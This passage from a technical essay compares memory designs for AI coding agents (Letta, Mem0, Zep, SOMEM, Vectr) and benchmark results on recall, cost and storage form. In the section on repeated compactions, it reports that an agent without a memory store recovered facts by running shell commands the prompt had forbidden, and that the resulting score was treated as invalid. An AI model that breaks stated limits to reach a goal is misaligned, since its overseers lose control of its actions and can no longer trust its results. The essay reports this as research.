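| Place in the prompt | Only some files are always loaded |

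The limit disappeared in stages. An early version of Letta's *Git-Backed Memory Repos*, a set of instructions for its agents, required a description and a limit in every file, and a check rejected any commit without them. A later version requires only the description. *MemFS*, Letta's manual page for the same system, once called the limit "an optional legacy character cap" and set it to 50,000 characters in its example, ten times the limit in most of Letta's block examples. The current page doesn't include a limit.

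Letta offers a command that estimates how many tokens the always-loaded files use, but it doesn't limit their growth. An agent that never runs the command gets no signal that its notes are filling the prompt.

Originally, the files in a folder called `system/` were always loaded into the prompt. For newer agents, the files at the top level of the repository are. Deeper folders have their own index files and stay out of the prompt until the agent needs them. The agent decides which files are always loaded by moving them, so it could keep the note about the port at the top level during the migration and move it to a reference folder afterwards.

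One practical reason to keep the descriptions is that they help an agent decide which files to read. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), a study of common mistakes in instruction files, warns against referring to other files without explaining what they are for. An agent may ignore such a file or load a long document it doesn't need. The study quotes one developer's instructions: "you have to pitch the agent on why and when to read the file." Paterson dislikes this kind of pitching, because a page with a dull summary can hold the detail the agent needs. But Letta's agents have no semantic search by default, so they depend on names, descriptions and ordinary text search.

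### Clutter, names and unchecked writing

Free-form notes tend to pile up. Letta itself writes that over long use memories "inevitably become less organized", and it supplies a routine that reorganizes them into 15 to 25 focused files. Anthropic suggests that developers whose agents leave cluttered memory files add an instruction to delete or rename old files and create new ones only when necessary.

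*CUAWright* (2026) gave an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a free-form workspace for computer tasks. The agent created 776 executable files and reused 192 of them (24.7%). These were scripts, not notes, and a script may be worth writing even if the agent uses it only once. But a notes folder would be less useful if three-quarters of its files were never reused.

Paterson replies that clutter does no harm, because semantic search never returns irrelevant pages. This is a fair answer for pages on unrelated subjects, but search will still return an outdated page on the right subject. Paterson's advice to include citations in every note helps more, because the agent can then check a suspicious page against its source.

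Inconsistent file names can also lead to duplicate notes. An agent might record the port in `db-notes.md` in session 2, then create `connection.md` with another version of it in session 5 because it didn't open the first file. *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* lists duplicate records among the main ways memory agents failed. Requiring unique labels wouldn't prevent such duplicates, because an agent could still create both "database" and "connection". Showing the agent its existing file names and descriptions before it writes, as Letta does, addresses the problem in either design.

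Notes kept in the project folder can also get mixed up with the work. Letta avoids this by keeping each agent's memory in a separate repository, and Anthropic avoids it by mounting the store outside the working directory. Both approaches lose the advantage Liao values most, a set of documents that colleagues can read and commit with the code. A team can get both benefits by putting durable project knowledge in the repository and progress notes elsewhere, but then the agent has to decide where each fact belongs.

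The remaining objection is that nothing checks what the agent writes. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* argues that typed notes encourage "concise entries with a clear role in later decisions". In *Is this machine playing?*, the researchers tried to get a similar effect with text alone. The agent's general-knowledge file started with a header instructing it to keep its notes minimal and organized, leave out dates and record how strong the evidence was. The rest of the file was blank, and the agent could ignore the header.

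Software can enforce some rules on files as well. Letta's commit check rejects a file without a description, a header with unknown fields, or a change to a read-only file, and the agent gets an error message that identifies the file and the rule. The software in SOMEM validates updates too, and the application behind Claude's memory tool can refuse any write. So a designer can have checks without storing memory as bounded entries. These checks mostly cover form. If the agent mistypes the new port as 6342, Letta's commit check will accept the file, and a 200-character field would also accept the number.

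## Whether the agent or its software should do the remembering

A note about the port helps session 3 only if session 2 wrote it and session 3 opens it. Structured memory tools and workspace notes usually let the agent decide what to save and what to read, and the main argument for this is that the agent can judge better than the harness. An agent that has just spent twenty minutes looking for the new port has good reason to save it. In a later session, the agent can look up the one detail it needs, whereas a harness has to guess what might be useful.

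This argument depends on the agent saving information and looking it up later. Some experiments from 2026 suggest that agents often don't. Others suggest that when software supplies memory without being asked, the agent ignores most of it.

### Recall as a chain

For a fact from one session to change what happens in another, the agent or the harness has to write it down, and the later session has to find it, read it correctly and use it:

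$$P(\text{recall}) = P(\text{write}) \cdot P(\text{find} \mid \text{written}) \cdot P(\text{read correctly} \mid \text{found}) \cdot P(\text{use} \mid \text{read})$$

Each factor is the chance of getting through one step given that the earlier ones succeeded, so the formula doesn't assume that the steps are independent. With made-up values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9, the product is about 0.62. None of the steps looks bad, yet the fact fails to arrive more than a third of the time. If a session needs five such facts and they fail independently, it gets all five only about 9% of the time. (A miss may cost only time, since the agent can often repeat the original search.)

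The product can't exceed its smallest factor. If an agent records one useful fact in ten, even a perfect search tool can't raise recall above 10%. With the values above, perfect finding would raise recall from 0.62 to 0.77, while perfect reading would raise it only to 0.65.

| Design | Link it mainly tries to strengthen | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Always-loaded entries | Finding, since the text is already in the prompt | The agent never saves the fact, or overlooks the entry |
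| Workspace notes | Writing, with familiar tools, and reading, with more context around each fact | No later session opens the right file |
| Automatic saving | Writing | The software leaves out the detail that matters |
| Automatic loading | Finding | The software picks the wrong text, or the agent ignores it |
| Notes with trigger conditions | Finding, and using, because the text arrives at the relevant moment | Nobody wrote the note, or its condition is wrong |

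People who favor automatic memory think that the real values for deliberate writing and finding are far below 0.9 and 0.8.

### A full store that the agent never opened

*Delivery, Not Storage* (Saha, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for that view. Swapnanil Saha, an independent developer, had built Vectr, a program that indexes code and stores notes for coding agents. Saha graded twelve runs of one coding task with different memory arrangements. In each run, Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5, had to make a component of Apache Camel, a large open-source Java project, release messages in reverse order. The code then had to pass an acceptance test and 42 regression tests.

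In one run, the store already held four notes relevant to the task, including a warning about one of the files. The memory tools were connected and the instruction files encouraged the agent to use them, but it made no memory calls in 114 turns. In five other runs, the store started empty and the agent wrote at most one note per run, although its instruction files mentioned memory 32 times.

Saha also ran the task twice with the same four notes, but used hooks, small programs that Claude Code runs at fixed moments, to put an index of the notes into the prompt. Both agents then used the memory tools on their own. One opened every note in the index within seconds, and the other ran a search after about 17 seconds. They finished in 95 and 102 turns and cost $5.22 and $6.09, compared with 114 turns and $6.23 for the agent that did not use its stored notes. Saha makes no claim about speed from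 so few runs, and estimates that a reliable percentage would need 15 to 20 runs per arrangement.

All twelve runs passed the tests, including three with no memory. The agent could work out what it needed from the code, so the one that ignored its notes lost little. It could not have worked out a port number that appears only in an operations log. Also, only one run had a filled store and no automatic delivery. If agents in that position looked at their notes half the time, a single run would still show no memory calls half the time. The result shows that encouragement in an instruction file can fail completely, but not how often it fails. The evidence on writing notes is a little firmer because it comes from five runs.

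### Conditions that bring a note back

Vectr can attach conditions to each note, which the harness checks without asking the model.

| Trigger | Condition | How it might apply to the port | Fired in the graded runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | The agent touches a matching file | It opens an old copy script | Yes |
| Symbol | The agent refers to a named piece of code | It looks up the `connect_db` function | No |
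| Meaning | The current activity is similar enough to the note | The user asks why the connection fails | Yes |
| Event | The session reaches a set point, such as its start, an edit or a compaction | Session 3 begins | Yes |
| Time | A date has passed, or enough time has gone by since the last delivery | The planned date of the move arrives | No |

A trigger can combine several conditions, all of which must hold, and a note can have several triggers, any of which is enough to show it. Unlike named entries and notes files, triggers can show the agent a note it didn't think to look for. For example, a path trigger would show the correction when the agent opened an old script containing 5432.

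In the two runs with hooks, the warning attached to a file appeared when the agent first touched that file, about 20 seconds into one run and 7 minutes into the other. Vectr recorded the delivery to avoid repeating it, and cleared the record after each compaction. In 75 logged checks, it never delivered a note at the wrong moment. However, the index had room for only three of the four notes, so the agent had to work out the missing fact from the code. An automatic system can therefore also omit a fact because of a size limit.

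Saha put the notes in the store before the runs and left automatic capture to future work. The experiment therefore tests whether notes can be found but doesn't address the problem of writing them.

### Ten facts and 138 compactions

Saha's other experiment tested whether facts survive when the harness repeatedly compacts the same conversation. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read ten invented facts, such as a build-freeze code and a rollback deadline, from a file that was deleted immediately afterwards. It then audited 64 source files in sixteen phases, and the harness compacted the conversation whenever it reached 100,000 tokens. At the end, the model had to write the ten facts into its report.

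In the run without a memory store, the first summary dropped all ten facts, and 106 of the 108 summaries contained none of them. The other two came just after a search by the agent happened to bring the facts back into view, and one compaction later the facts were gone again. In the other run, Vectr stored the ten facts as one-line notes and put them back into the prompt after each of the 138 compactions, using about 240 tokens each time. In that run, 85 of the 138 summaries, including the last 72, still contained none of the facts, but the agent no longer depended on the summaries.

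Both final reports contained all ten facts. The agent without a store had searched Claude Code's saved session files and copied the facts out, using shell commands that the prompt for every phase had forbidden. Saha reasonably treats this score as invalid, but it does show that the agent could find the facts once the prompt told it that ten existed. In the Camel task, the agent seems to have ignored its store because it didn't suspect that there was anything worth looking for. Saha cites a benchmark called TriggerBench with a similar result, that models are much worse at acting on a standing instruction at the right time than at retrieving a fact on request.

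Automatic delivery had drawbacks. The run with the store took 21% more turns and cost 36% more than the run without it. Its audit was less complete, scoring 0.70 against 0.93, though a tighter cap on how much the agent could read at once may explain some of that. The store protected only what was in it. Nobody had stored the task plan, so the agent lost track of the plan and late in the run was working on "Phase 52" of a sixteen-phase job.

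These results rest on one run per condition, with a small model and invented facts. Both experiments used the same codebase, agent product and family of models. All 138 deliveries succeeded, which mostly confirms that the software worked as Saha had programmed it, and that should carry over to other tasks. The losses in the summaries came from the model's behavior, and a larger model might summarize better. Saha chose the ten facts to save, so the results don't show whether an automatic system would have saved them.

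### Software that does the writing

The strongest argument for automatic saving is that software can automatically review every conversation afterwards, whereas an agent has to decide what to write while it is busy with a task and can't yet tell which details will matter. Saha adds an analogy with some classic experiments in which people recalled as much without being told to memorize anything as when they tried to. The analogy is a good reason to try the design, but it is hardly evidence about language models.

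Mem0, a memory system from the company of the same name, shows how such software works. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, describe these steps:

1. When a new pair of messages arrives, usually one from the user and one from the assistant, a model receives it along with a summary of the whole conversation and the ten messages before it.
2. The model extracts facts worth keeping from the new pair.
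3. For each fact, a search by meaning retrieves the ten most similar memories already in the store.
4. The model compares them and picks an operation. It can add the fact, update an existing memory with it, delete a memory that it contradicts, or do nothing.

If the migration agent tells its user that the database has moved to port 6432, Mem0 should extract that fact, find the old memory about port 5432, and delete or rewrite it. The agent doesn't have to remember that the old note exists, which is where a deliberate system often goes wrong. But this works only if the fact appears in the text Mem0 reads. In the coding setup tested in *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026), Mem0 read the conversation without the tool calls and their results. An agent that found the port in a log and reconnected without mentioning it would leave Mem0 nothing to extract. Software built for chat can miss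 much of what a coding agent learns, because so much of it appears in tool output.

Zep, a commercial memory service, also extracts facts but keeps the old ones, with dates (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, *Zep*, 2025). The system stores each message unaltered as an "episode" and uses a model to pick out the people, places and things it mentions. The system merges duplicates by comparing names and summaries. Each fact becomes a link between two of these entities in a graph, such as one from the database to a port.

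Every link has four times attached to it. Two of them record when the fact held in the world, and the other two record when the system added it and when the system marked it as out of date. Suppose the agent noted the old port on March 1, the service moved on March 3, and the agent found the log entry on March 5:

| Fact | True from | True until | Added to Zep | Marked out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
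| Database uses port 5432 | Unknown | March 3 | March 1 | March 5 |
| Database uses port 6432 | March 3 | – | March 5 | – |

When a model judges that a new link contradicts an old one over the same period, Zep ends the old fact at the moment the new one began:

$$t_{\text{invalid}}^{\text{old}} = t_{\text{valid}}^{\text{new}}$$

This lets Zep answer questions that Mem0's basic version can't answer after a deletion, such as which port a failed job on March 2 would have tried. Mem0's graph version also keeps outdated links, marking them as invalid. To retrieve facts for an agent, Zep searches by meaning, by keyword and along the graph's links, then ranks the results and returns the facts with their dates so that the model can tell the old port from the new one.

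Both teams report good results on questions about long chats. But Adler and Zehavi (2026) argue in *Storage Is Not Memory* that any system that extracts facts when saving has the order wrong, because it discards text before anyone knows the question, and no later search can recover that text. The objection applies fully to Mem0's basic version if nobody keeps the conversation elsewhere. It applies only partly to Zep, which keeps the original messages and links them to the facts extracted from them. However, the search that Rasmussen and colleagues describe covers facts, entities and summaries, so a detail the extractor skipped would still be hard to find. A newer extractor, *MemReader* (2026), can wait for more context before saving a piece of information, or filter it out, but this doesn't help with a detail it wrongly filters out.

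### Consolidation between sessions

Other systems let software improve the memory while the agent is idle or busy with something else. *Sleep-time Compute* (2025) sets out the idea in general form. Normally a model receives a question $q$ and some context $c$ together and does all its thinking while the user waits, with a budget of $B$:

$$T_B(q, c) \to a$$

With sleep-time compute, a model works through the context in advance, and a later call answers from the result with a smaller budget $b$:

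$$S(c) \to c', \qquad T_b(q, c') \to a$$

The model that prepares $c'$ doesn't have the question, so it has to predict what will matter, as the agent did in the middle of its task. However, it has more time and no other task to do.

Letta built this into its platform as a second agent, called the sleep-time agent. By default, it runs every five steps, receives the new messages, and can rewrite the main agent's memory blocks. The main agent can read those blocks without waiting for the sleep-time agent to finish. Running the sleep-time agent more often uses more tokens but gives it more time to revise, according to Letta (2025). In the migration, the sleep-time agent could write the new port into the "database" block a few steps after the main agent reconnected, even if the main agent never saved anything, provided the session lasted until the next update. For Letta's newer file-based agents,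 *Memory & dreaming* describes a command that builds up a project's memory by inspecting the repository and reviewing earlier coding sessions.

Anthropic's version, called dreaming, works on whole sessions. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, a dream reads an existing memory store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions, then writes a new store with duplicates merged, outdated entries replaced and new observations added. It does not change the old store, so a developer who dislikes the new one can discard it. A dream typically takes from minutes to a few hours, and its cost grows roughly in proportion to the number and length of the sessions. Anthropic still offers dreaming only as a research preview.

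Dreaming takes the decision away from the agent, but a developer still starts the dream, chooses the sessions, and decides whether future agents get the new store. The developer can also say what to focus on. In Anthropic's sample code, the instruction is to concentrate on coding style and "ignore one-off debugging notes." That is sensible for a store of preferences, but in the migration it could well remove the port, because the record of how session 2 found it looks very much like a one-off debugging note.

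### Telling the agent to look first

One reply is that agents ignore their memory because nobody insists that they use it. When a developer includes Claude's memory tool in a request, Anthropic automatically adds a system prompt instruction that opens, "IMPORTANT: ALWAYS VIEW YOUR MEMORY DIRECTORY BEFORE DOING ANYTHING ELSE." The rest tells the model to check for earlier progress, record its own as it works, and assume that its context could disappear at any moment. The aim is to make the agent save and find notes more reliably while letting it choose what to save and open.

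Saha regards this as a concession that models won't use memory voluntarily, which is at least partly right. The software always supplies the reminder, and the agent only has to comply. Even then, the agent sees only a list of file names and sizes and has to guess which file to open. A check at the start of a session also comes too early for facts whose relevance becomes clear only later. At the start of session 3, for example, the agent may not yet expect trouble with the database.

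Anthropic says Claude checks its memory directory before starting a task, but doesn't report how often. In Saha's run with the ignored store, the agent's instruction files contained ordinary guidance, so that run doesn't test Anthropic's much blunter wording. In one of Xu and colleagues' setups, Mem0 offered a memory shared across projects that the agent had to request explicitly, and over 2,000 tasks it never did. In another, the system's prompt suggested searching a library of past bug fixes after reproducing the bug and before editing any code. The agents did search the library, and 709 of the previews they received led them to open the full text. The two setups differ in many ways, but one plausible explanation is that an instruction works better when it ties the search to a definite point in the work. Anthropic's instruction does this too.

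### Memory that arrives and goes unused

The main objection to automatic delivery is that the agent may not use what it receives. Xu and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from twelve Python projects. They tested three memory systems in four configurations, running each configuration four times on all 500 tasks, for 8,000 runs. A no-memory baseline completed 73.0% of the tasks, and every configuration came within 0.4 percentage points of that, which is less than the baseline varied between runs. But memory raised the cost per task by 9% in the cheapest configuration and 293% in the most expensive.

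To find out why, the researchers had another model follow each piece of delivered memory through the rest of the run. It judged whether the text was relevant, whether the agent already had the information, whether the agent acted on it, and what resulted. On average, 71.5% to 98.6% of the entries in a delivery were irrelevant. The agents also left 51% to 80% of the relevant entries unused, depending on the system, and much of what they ignored was new to them.

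These figures put a rough number on the last link of the chain. If an agent uses only 20% to 49% of the relevant memory it receives, then even with perfect finding the earlier example gives

$$0.9 \times 1 \times 0.95 \times (0.20 \text{ to } 0.49) \approx 0.17 \text{ to } 0.42,$$

which is worse than the 0.62 for deliberate memory with optimistic values. The comparison is too harsh, because an entry can be relevant to a task without the agent needing it, and an agent can reasonably skip advice it has no use for. But it shows why putting a fact in the prompt doesn't settle the matter.

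When agents did act on a memory, it helped in 421 of 714 cases and harmed in 16. Most of the rest were unclear. About two-thirds of the runs with a beneficial memory were on tasks that the baseline had solved every time, which helps explain why the overall success rate hardly changed.

The harm came more from misapplied memories than from false ones, as the evidence contradicted only 3 of the 16 harmful memories. In one case, an automatically created guide to an earlier bug in Napoleon, a component of the Sphinx documentation tool, led the agent to search Napoleon again, although the new bug was elsewhere. The agent lost several steps before a test ruled Napoleon out, and then fixed the right file.

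In these results, how closely the text fitted the task seems to matter more than whether the agent or its software started the search. One of the systems, from Tencent, put a catalog of stored procedures into every model call and let the agent open the full text of any of them. The full texts made up 2% of the memory text delivered and 86% of the beneficial entries. The agent chose what to open, but from a catalog that the software supplied. With Mem0, a single automatic search at the start of each task produced 76% of the beneficial entries from 13% of the delivered text, and most of the remaining text presumably came from searches that the agent ran itself. A short automatic index with details on request, which Letta and Claude Code also use, fits this evidence well.

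The tasks in this experiment were separate bug fixes, each with the full code available. An agent could do most of them without knowing anything about the previous ones, so memory could add little. A ten-session migration depends much more on what the agent learned in earlier sessions, so the near-zero effect may not carry over.

### Choosing which sessions to keep

Storing everything is a problem even if the agent never sees most of it, because in a store of fixed size every trivial entry pushes out something else. An automatic system could instead save only the conversations that will matter later. In *Personalize-then-Store*, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to test whether models can tell which those are. They simulated 20 users who talked with an assistant over more than a year, averaging 54 sessions per user. Some sessions belonged to long projects and others were one-off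 questions, and the same topic could be either, depending on the user. One user might be planning a honeymoon over many months, while another asked about travel only on a whim.

The researchers ran Mem0 and two other memory systems with room for 200 entries, and gave each a gate that decided after every session whether the system should process it. A simple gate saw only the current session. Another also saw short summaries of recent sessions. A third kept a running note of the user's projects and which sessions belonged to them. The table gives the gates' error rates with the model GPT-5 mini, along with two reference cases whose error rates follow from their definitions.

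| Method | Important sessions skipped | One-off sessions stored | How well important facts survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store everything | 0% | 100% | Baseline |
| Perfect gate | 0% | 0% | Much better |
| This session only | 30% | 26% | Worse |
| With recent summaries | 29% | 21% | Worse |
| With a note of projects | 2% | 65% | Slightly better |

A perfect gate kept far more of the important facts in the store, and the assistant then answered more questions correctly. The gain was largest when the store held only 100 or 200 entries, though some of it remained at 500. But the perfect gate had the true profile of every user, which no real system has, and the two simpler gates did worse than no gate. The errors in the table suggest this is because storing a one-off session wastes only a few places in the store, while skipping an important session loses everything in it. The gate with the project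 note did best by coming close to storing everything, including nearly two-thirds of the one-off sessions.

This is a reason for designers to err on the side of saving, at least where storage is cheap and the software can filter again before anything reaches the prompt. The simulated users chatted about topics such as recipes and travel, so the error rates may not hold for coding work, where it may be easier to tell a long migration from a quick question.

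The gate with the project note also made mistakes after a project ended. In a longer version of the benchmark, some users finished a long project and then asked only occasional questions about the same subject. The gate had classified their sessions correctly until then, but it kept assigning the new sessions to the finished project and storing them. The simplest gate, which had no history to mislead it, was as accurate after the change as before.

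## What each form of storage preserves for later recall

A system can store a session by keeping the messages word for word, writing documents about them, or reducing them to short entries. Researchers mostly compare these forms by asking a model questions about old conversations and counting the right answers.

### LoCoMo, LongMemEval and BEAM

Three sets of questions account for most of the published scores. LoCoMo has ten two-person conversations that average 27 sessions and 588 turns. Some of its questions require only a single fact, while others require the model to combine facts from several places, work out a date or draw an inference.

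*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is a test closer to the way people use an assistant. Each of its 500 questions comes with a history of chats between a user and an AI, about 50 sessions and 115,000 tokens in the standard version. The user reveals facts in passing, for example by asking about car insurance without announcing a new car. Some questions concern facts that changed during the chats, and the model should decline to answer the 30 that rest on a false premise.

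Many such histories string together unrelated chats, so the parts are easy to tell apart. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces BEAM, a benchmark of 100 generated conversations that each follow one storyline and run from 100,000 to 10 million tokens. Each conversation has 20 questions. BEAM also tests whether a model notices contradictions, puts events in order and obeys an instruction the user gave long before.

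Scoring is harder than it sounds. Some studies measure the overlap in words between the model's answer and a reference answer:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $P$ is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, and $R$ is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. If the reference is "port 6432", the correct reply "it moved to port 6432" scores 0.57 and the wrong reply "port 5432" scores 0.50.

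Most recent studies use a second model as the judge instead. In LongMemEval, the judge's verdicts matched those of human experts more than 97% of the time. For BEAM, annotators break the ideal answer into separate points, and the judge gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. Fu and colleagues used a much looser LoCoMo prompt, under which the judge should accept an answer "as long as it touches on the same topic as the gold answer".

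The choice of judge can affect scores more than the choice of memory method. On BEAM's million-token conversations, Fu and colleagues' system passed 69% of questions with GPT-4o mini as judge and 84% with GPT-6 Sol. On the shorter conversations, where they used one judge, the best and worst of eight methods were 14.5 points apart. Scores from different papers are therefore hardly comparable.

All three benchmarks also leave out the agent's own work. The model answers questions about a finished conversation, and it can tell from each question that there is something to find, as it could from the starting key in MemGPT's lookup test. A high score shows that a memory still contains a fact and that a model looking for it can find it, but not that an agent would look for it while working.

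### Documents with the originals behind them

Fu and colleagues' system, SOMEM, keeps every message unaltered in a layer that the agent can't edit, beneath the documents that the agent organizes itself. Each statement in a document has a footnote with the date of the event and a pointer to the messages that support it. The migration agent might write "The database moved to port 6432", with a footnote pointing to the part of session 2 where it read the operations log. A small, size-limited file called Core holds standing preferences and is in the prompt for every question.

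The software checks each edit to confirm that the originals are intact, links and references point to something that exists, dates are valid and Core fits its limit. If a check fails, the previous version stays in place.

When answering a question, the model receives Core, the recent notes and a list of files. It can then search and read for up to 20 turns on LoCoMo. It can search by meaning or with BM25, a standard keyword method that favors passages containing the query's rarer words.

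Fu and colleagues compared SOMEM with six other memory systems and with a model that had the whole conversation in its prompt. GPT-6 Luna did the writing and answering in every case. The table gives the percentage of LoCoMo questions answered correctly, including two runs in which the researchers hid one of SOMEM's layers.

| What the model could use | Single fact | Several facts | Inference | Time | All 1,540 questions |
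|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 94.17 | 80.85 | 45.83 | 72.59 | 84.22 |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 83.83 | 76.95 | 53.12 | 82.24 | 80.32 |
| A-Mem (linked notes that later ones can revise) | 62.78 | 55.67 | 41.67 | 62.31 | 60.06 |
| SOMEM | 94.53 | 83.33 | 59.38 | 88.16 | 88.96 |
| SOMEM without the originals | 83.35 | 82.98 | 52.08 | 78.50 | 80.32 |
| SOMEM without the documents | 92.51 | 76.95 | 57.29 | 85.67 | 86.04 |

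Hiding the originals lowered SOMEM's score by 8.6 points (95% interval 6.1 to 11.7), to exactly Mem0's score. On this test, then, an agent's carefully organized prose preserved no more than Mem0's short facts did, though the documents were better for questions that combine several facts and Mem0's entries were better for questions about time.

Hiding the documents lowered the score by only 2.9 points (0.9 to 5.0). A model with only the original messages and a search tool still scored higher than one with the whole conversation in its prompt, and its final request was a quarter as long as with the full system. Its score fell most on questions that combine several facts, which the documents had already gathered. Core and the three automatic views (by time, relation and recency) made no measurable difference to the total score, but LoCoMo doesn't test standing instructions, which are what Core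 is for.

The comparison puts the documents at a slight disadvantage because the agent wrote them knowing that the originals would remain available. The researchers hid the originals only during the answering stage. An agent that expected to lose access to the originals might have written more down.

An agent using the originals also needs to be able to search them more than once. On a sample of 100 LoCoMo questions, a different model, GPT-5.6 Luna, answered 64% correctly after a single keyword search of the originals and 52% after a single search by meaning. It answered 89% correctly when given the whole conversation and 94% with SOMEM.

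### Changed facts and the assistant's side of the conversation

On LongMemEval, SOMEM's lead shrank to two points, and the categories diverged sharply. LightMem, another system that extracts facts, came second.

| What the model could use | Changed facts | Several sessions | What the assistant said | All 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 92.31 | 51.13 | 96.43 | 65.80 |
| Mem0 | 91.03 | 60.90 | 76.79 | 72.80 |
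| LightMem | 91.67 | 75.56 | 25.00 | 74.50 |
| SOMEM | 77.56 | 58.65 | 99.11 | 76.50 |

SOMEM trailed both systems that store entries on questions about changed facts, which are the closest these benchmarks come to the database port example. Mem0 also had the best score for updated facts on BEAM, 58.75 against SOMEM's 48.75, probably because it had rewritten or deleted the outdated facts. A search of SOMEM's original messages can return the one about port 5432 without the later correction.

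The model given the whole history, where both values appear in order, did best on changed facts, so keeping the old value isn't harmful in itself. The weakness also depends on the model. With DeepSeek V4 Flash writing and reading, SOMEM reached 91% on changed facts and 90.2% overall.

Entries did worst on questions about what the assistant had said. LightMem answered a quarter of them correctly, presumably because its extractor concentrates on facts about the user. That focus may be reasonable for a chatbot that remembers someone's diet, but not for a coding agent, which learns mostly from its own tool output.

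The systems' scores were closer together on BEAM's shorter conversations. SOMEM scored 54.02, a model given the whole conversation 50.92, A-Mem 50.51 and Mem0 49.00. SOMEM's advantage came largely from questions about time. It did poorly on questions the conversation didn't answer, scoring 23.75 against 32.50 for the model given the whole conversation. Perhaps a model with a lot of searchable text can always find something that looks close enough to an answer.

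Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover questions about conversations and don't show how an agent would perform tasks over a long period. They ran each condition of the LoCoMo experiment once and did not systematically compare the judge's decisions with people's. The software can confirm that a footnote leads to a real message, but not that the message supports the statement it is cited for.

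### Ledgers and family trees

LoCoMo and LongMemEval may also be too easy for simple search, which has outscored elaborate memory systems on both. *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* describes StructMemEval, a benchmark whose questions a model can't answer by finding a few relevant messages. The model has to work out who is related to whom from scattered remarks, settle debts after dozens of shared expenses, follow a person who keeps moving, or compare how much someone liked two kinds of film. The researchers cleared the recent conversation after every message, so the file-based agent they tested had to answer from what it had stored.

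On the 51 hardest scenarios, a system that only searched stored messages scored 0.06 out of 1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Mem0 scored 0.30, and Mem-agent, which writes Markdown files with no fixed layout, scored 0.59. The paper cautions against ranking the systems by these scores because each ran at its default settings. Search did better than the memory agents on small problems, where all the relevant messages fit in its results.

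The researchers then gave the agents a hint that briefly described how a person would organize notes for the task. In an earlier round of tests on changing situations, the hint raised Mem-agent's score from 64% to 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Mem0's from 62% to 81%. The hint made more difference than the choice between the two systems.

In one example, a user with neighbors in Bali and Montreal moves from one to the other. Without the hint, the agent kept a file for each person and marked all of them "neighbor". When the user moved, it updated only the user's location, so everyone was still marked as a neighbor. With the hint, it listed neighbors by city in the user's own file, and the move required a single change. In the migration, correcting the port takes three edits if three notes each contain it, but only one if they all refer to a single entry for connection details. These cases favor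 keeping each fact in one clearly designated entry, whether in a database or a file.

Gemini 3.1 Pro got 98% of the family-tree questions right even without a hint. The more recent GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro overall without hints, at 0.35 and 0.27, each in a single run.

Almost every agent failed to track shared expenses correctly, with or without a hint. The agents usually built a sensible ledger and then skipped a payment, entered one twice or made one up. One ledger included a €15 sandwich that nobody had mentioned. Even rare errors can make a total wrong. If an agent records each payment correctly with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, a ledger of $n$ payments is entirely right with probability $p^n$. For $p = 0.99$, that is about 61% after 50 payments and 8% after 250. If the original messages still exist, someone can use them to recalculate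 the total.

Software can also choose the structure. *Choosing How to Remember* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes FluxMem, which stores each stretch of conversation as a sequence in time, a graph of relations or a hierarchy of topics. A very small neural network chooses among them based on twelve features of the conversation. To train it, the researchers ran the agent on past conversations with each structure and labelled the one that led to the best results as correct.

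FluxMem answered 72.4% of the questions in PersonaMem, a multiple-choice test about user preferences, compared with 63.3% for the next best system. On LoCoMo its average F1 was 51.2 against 46.4. Removing the graph lowered its F1 on multi-fact questions by 6.6 points, and removing the sequence or the hierarchy also hurt performance, so more than one structure was useful. The experiments don't include a version that keeps all three structures and picks one at random, so they don't measure how much the network's choices contribute.

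### Slots against search

The design closest to named, bounded entries is a set of slots, each holding the latest value of one fact. *Retrieval Beats Cheap Structured Memory* (2026) compares slots with six other strategies, including the full conversation, append-only notes, BM25 search over the original turns, and slots combined with search. The hypothesis was that slots would do best where facts change, because each new value replaces the old one.

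On 72 LongMemEval questions about changed facts, slots got only 37.5% right, while BM25 search got 73.6%. The cause was the small model (8 billion parameters) that filled in the slots. A model with 70 billion parameters raised the score by 29.2 points, which would bring slots to about 67%, still below BM25, if the figures refer to the same 72 questions. But using the larger model to fill the slots cost 1.8 times as much as sending the entire history with every question, and the slots were meant to save money.

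On 160 LoCoMo questions, BM25 search cost 4.8% as much as prompting with the full conversation. It answered 39.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 30.6% for the full conversation, a difference that could be due to chance. In Fu and colleagues' sample, a single BM25 search scored 25 points lower than the full conversation. The results probably differ in large part because of the models used, since a strong model can make much better use of a long prompt.

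BM25 search found only about 13% of the turns containing the evidence for 281 LoCoMo questions that combine several facts. It also scored 10.2 points below the full history on 254 LongMemEval questions about time, several sessions or missing information. Only the combination of slots and search was statistically level with the full history, which supports using short entries together with the original text.

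*Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) compares three ways of storing LoCoMo conversations: raw chunks, extracted facts in the style of Mem0, and summaries in the style of MemGPT. Each was combined with three search methods. Accuracy varied by about 20 points across search methods but only 3 to 8 points across forms of storage. Raw chunks, which need the least processing, matched or beat the other forms.

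### What it costs to build and to ask

Extraction runs a model on every message, even if no one later asks about it. In *Agent Memory: Characterization and System Implications of Stateful Long-Horizon Workloads*, Omri, Gan and colleagues measured the resources this uses for ten memory designs, including MemGPT's as implemented by Letta. Each design had to process five LongMemEval histories of about 360,000 tokens and answer 300 questions, using a 32-billion-parameter model on a single graphics processor.

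| System | Correct | Total time | Model calls | Energy per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 search over the original text | 47.0% | 16 minutes | 300 | 4 kJ |
| A-Mem | 42.7% | 11.8 hours | 19,230 | 116 kJ |
| Mem0 | 32.0% | 4.0 hours | 4,538 | 51 kJ |
| Letta | 27.7% | 14.4 hours | 18,394 | 186 kJ |

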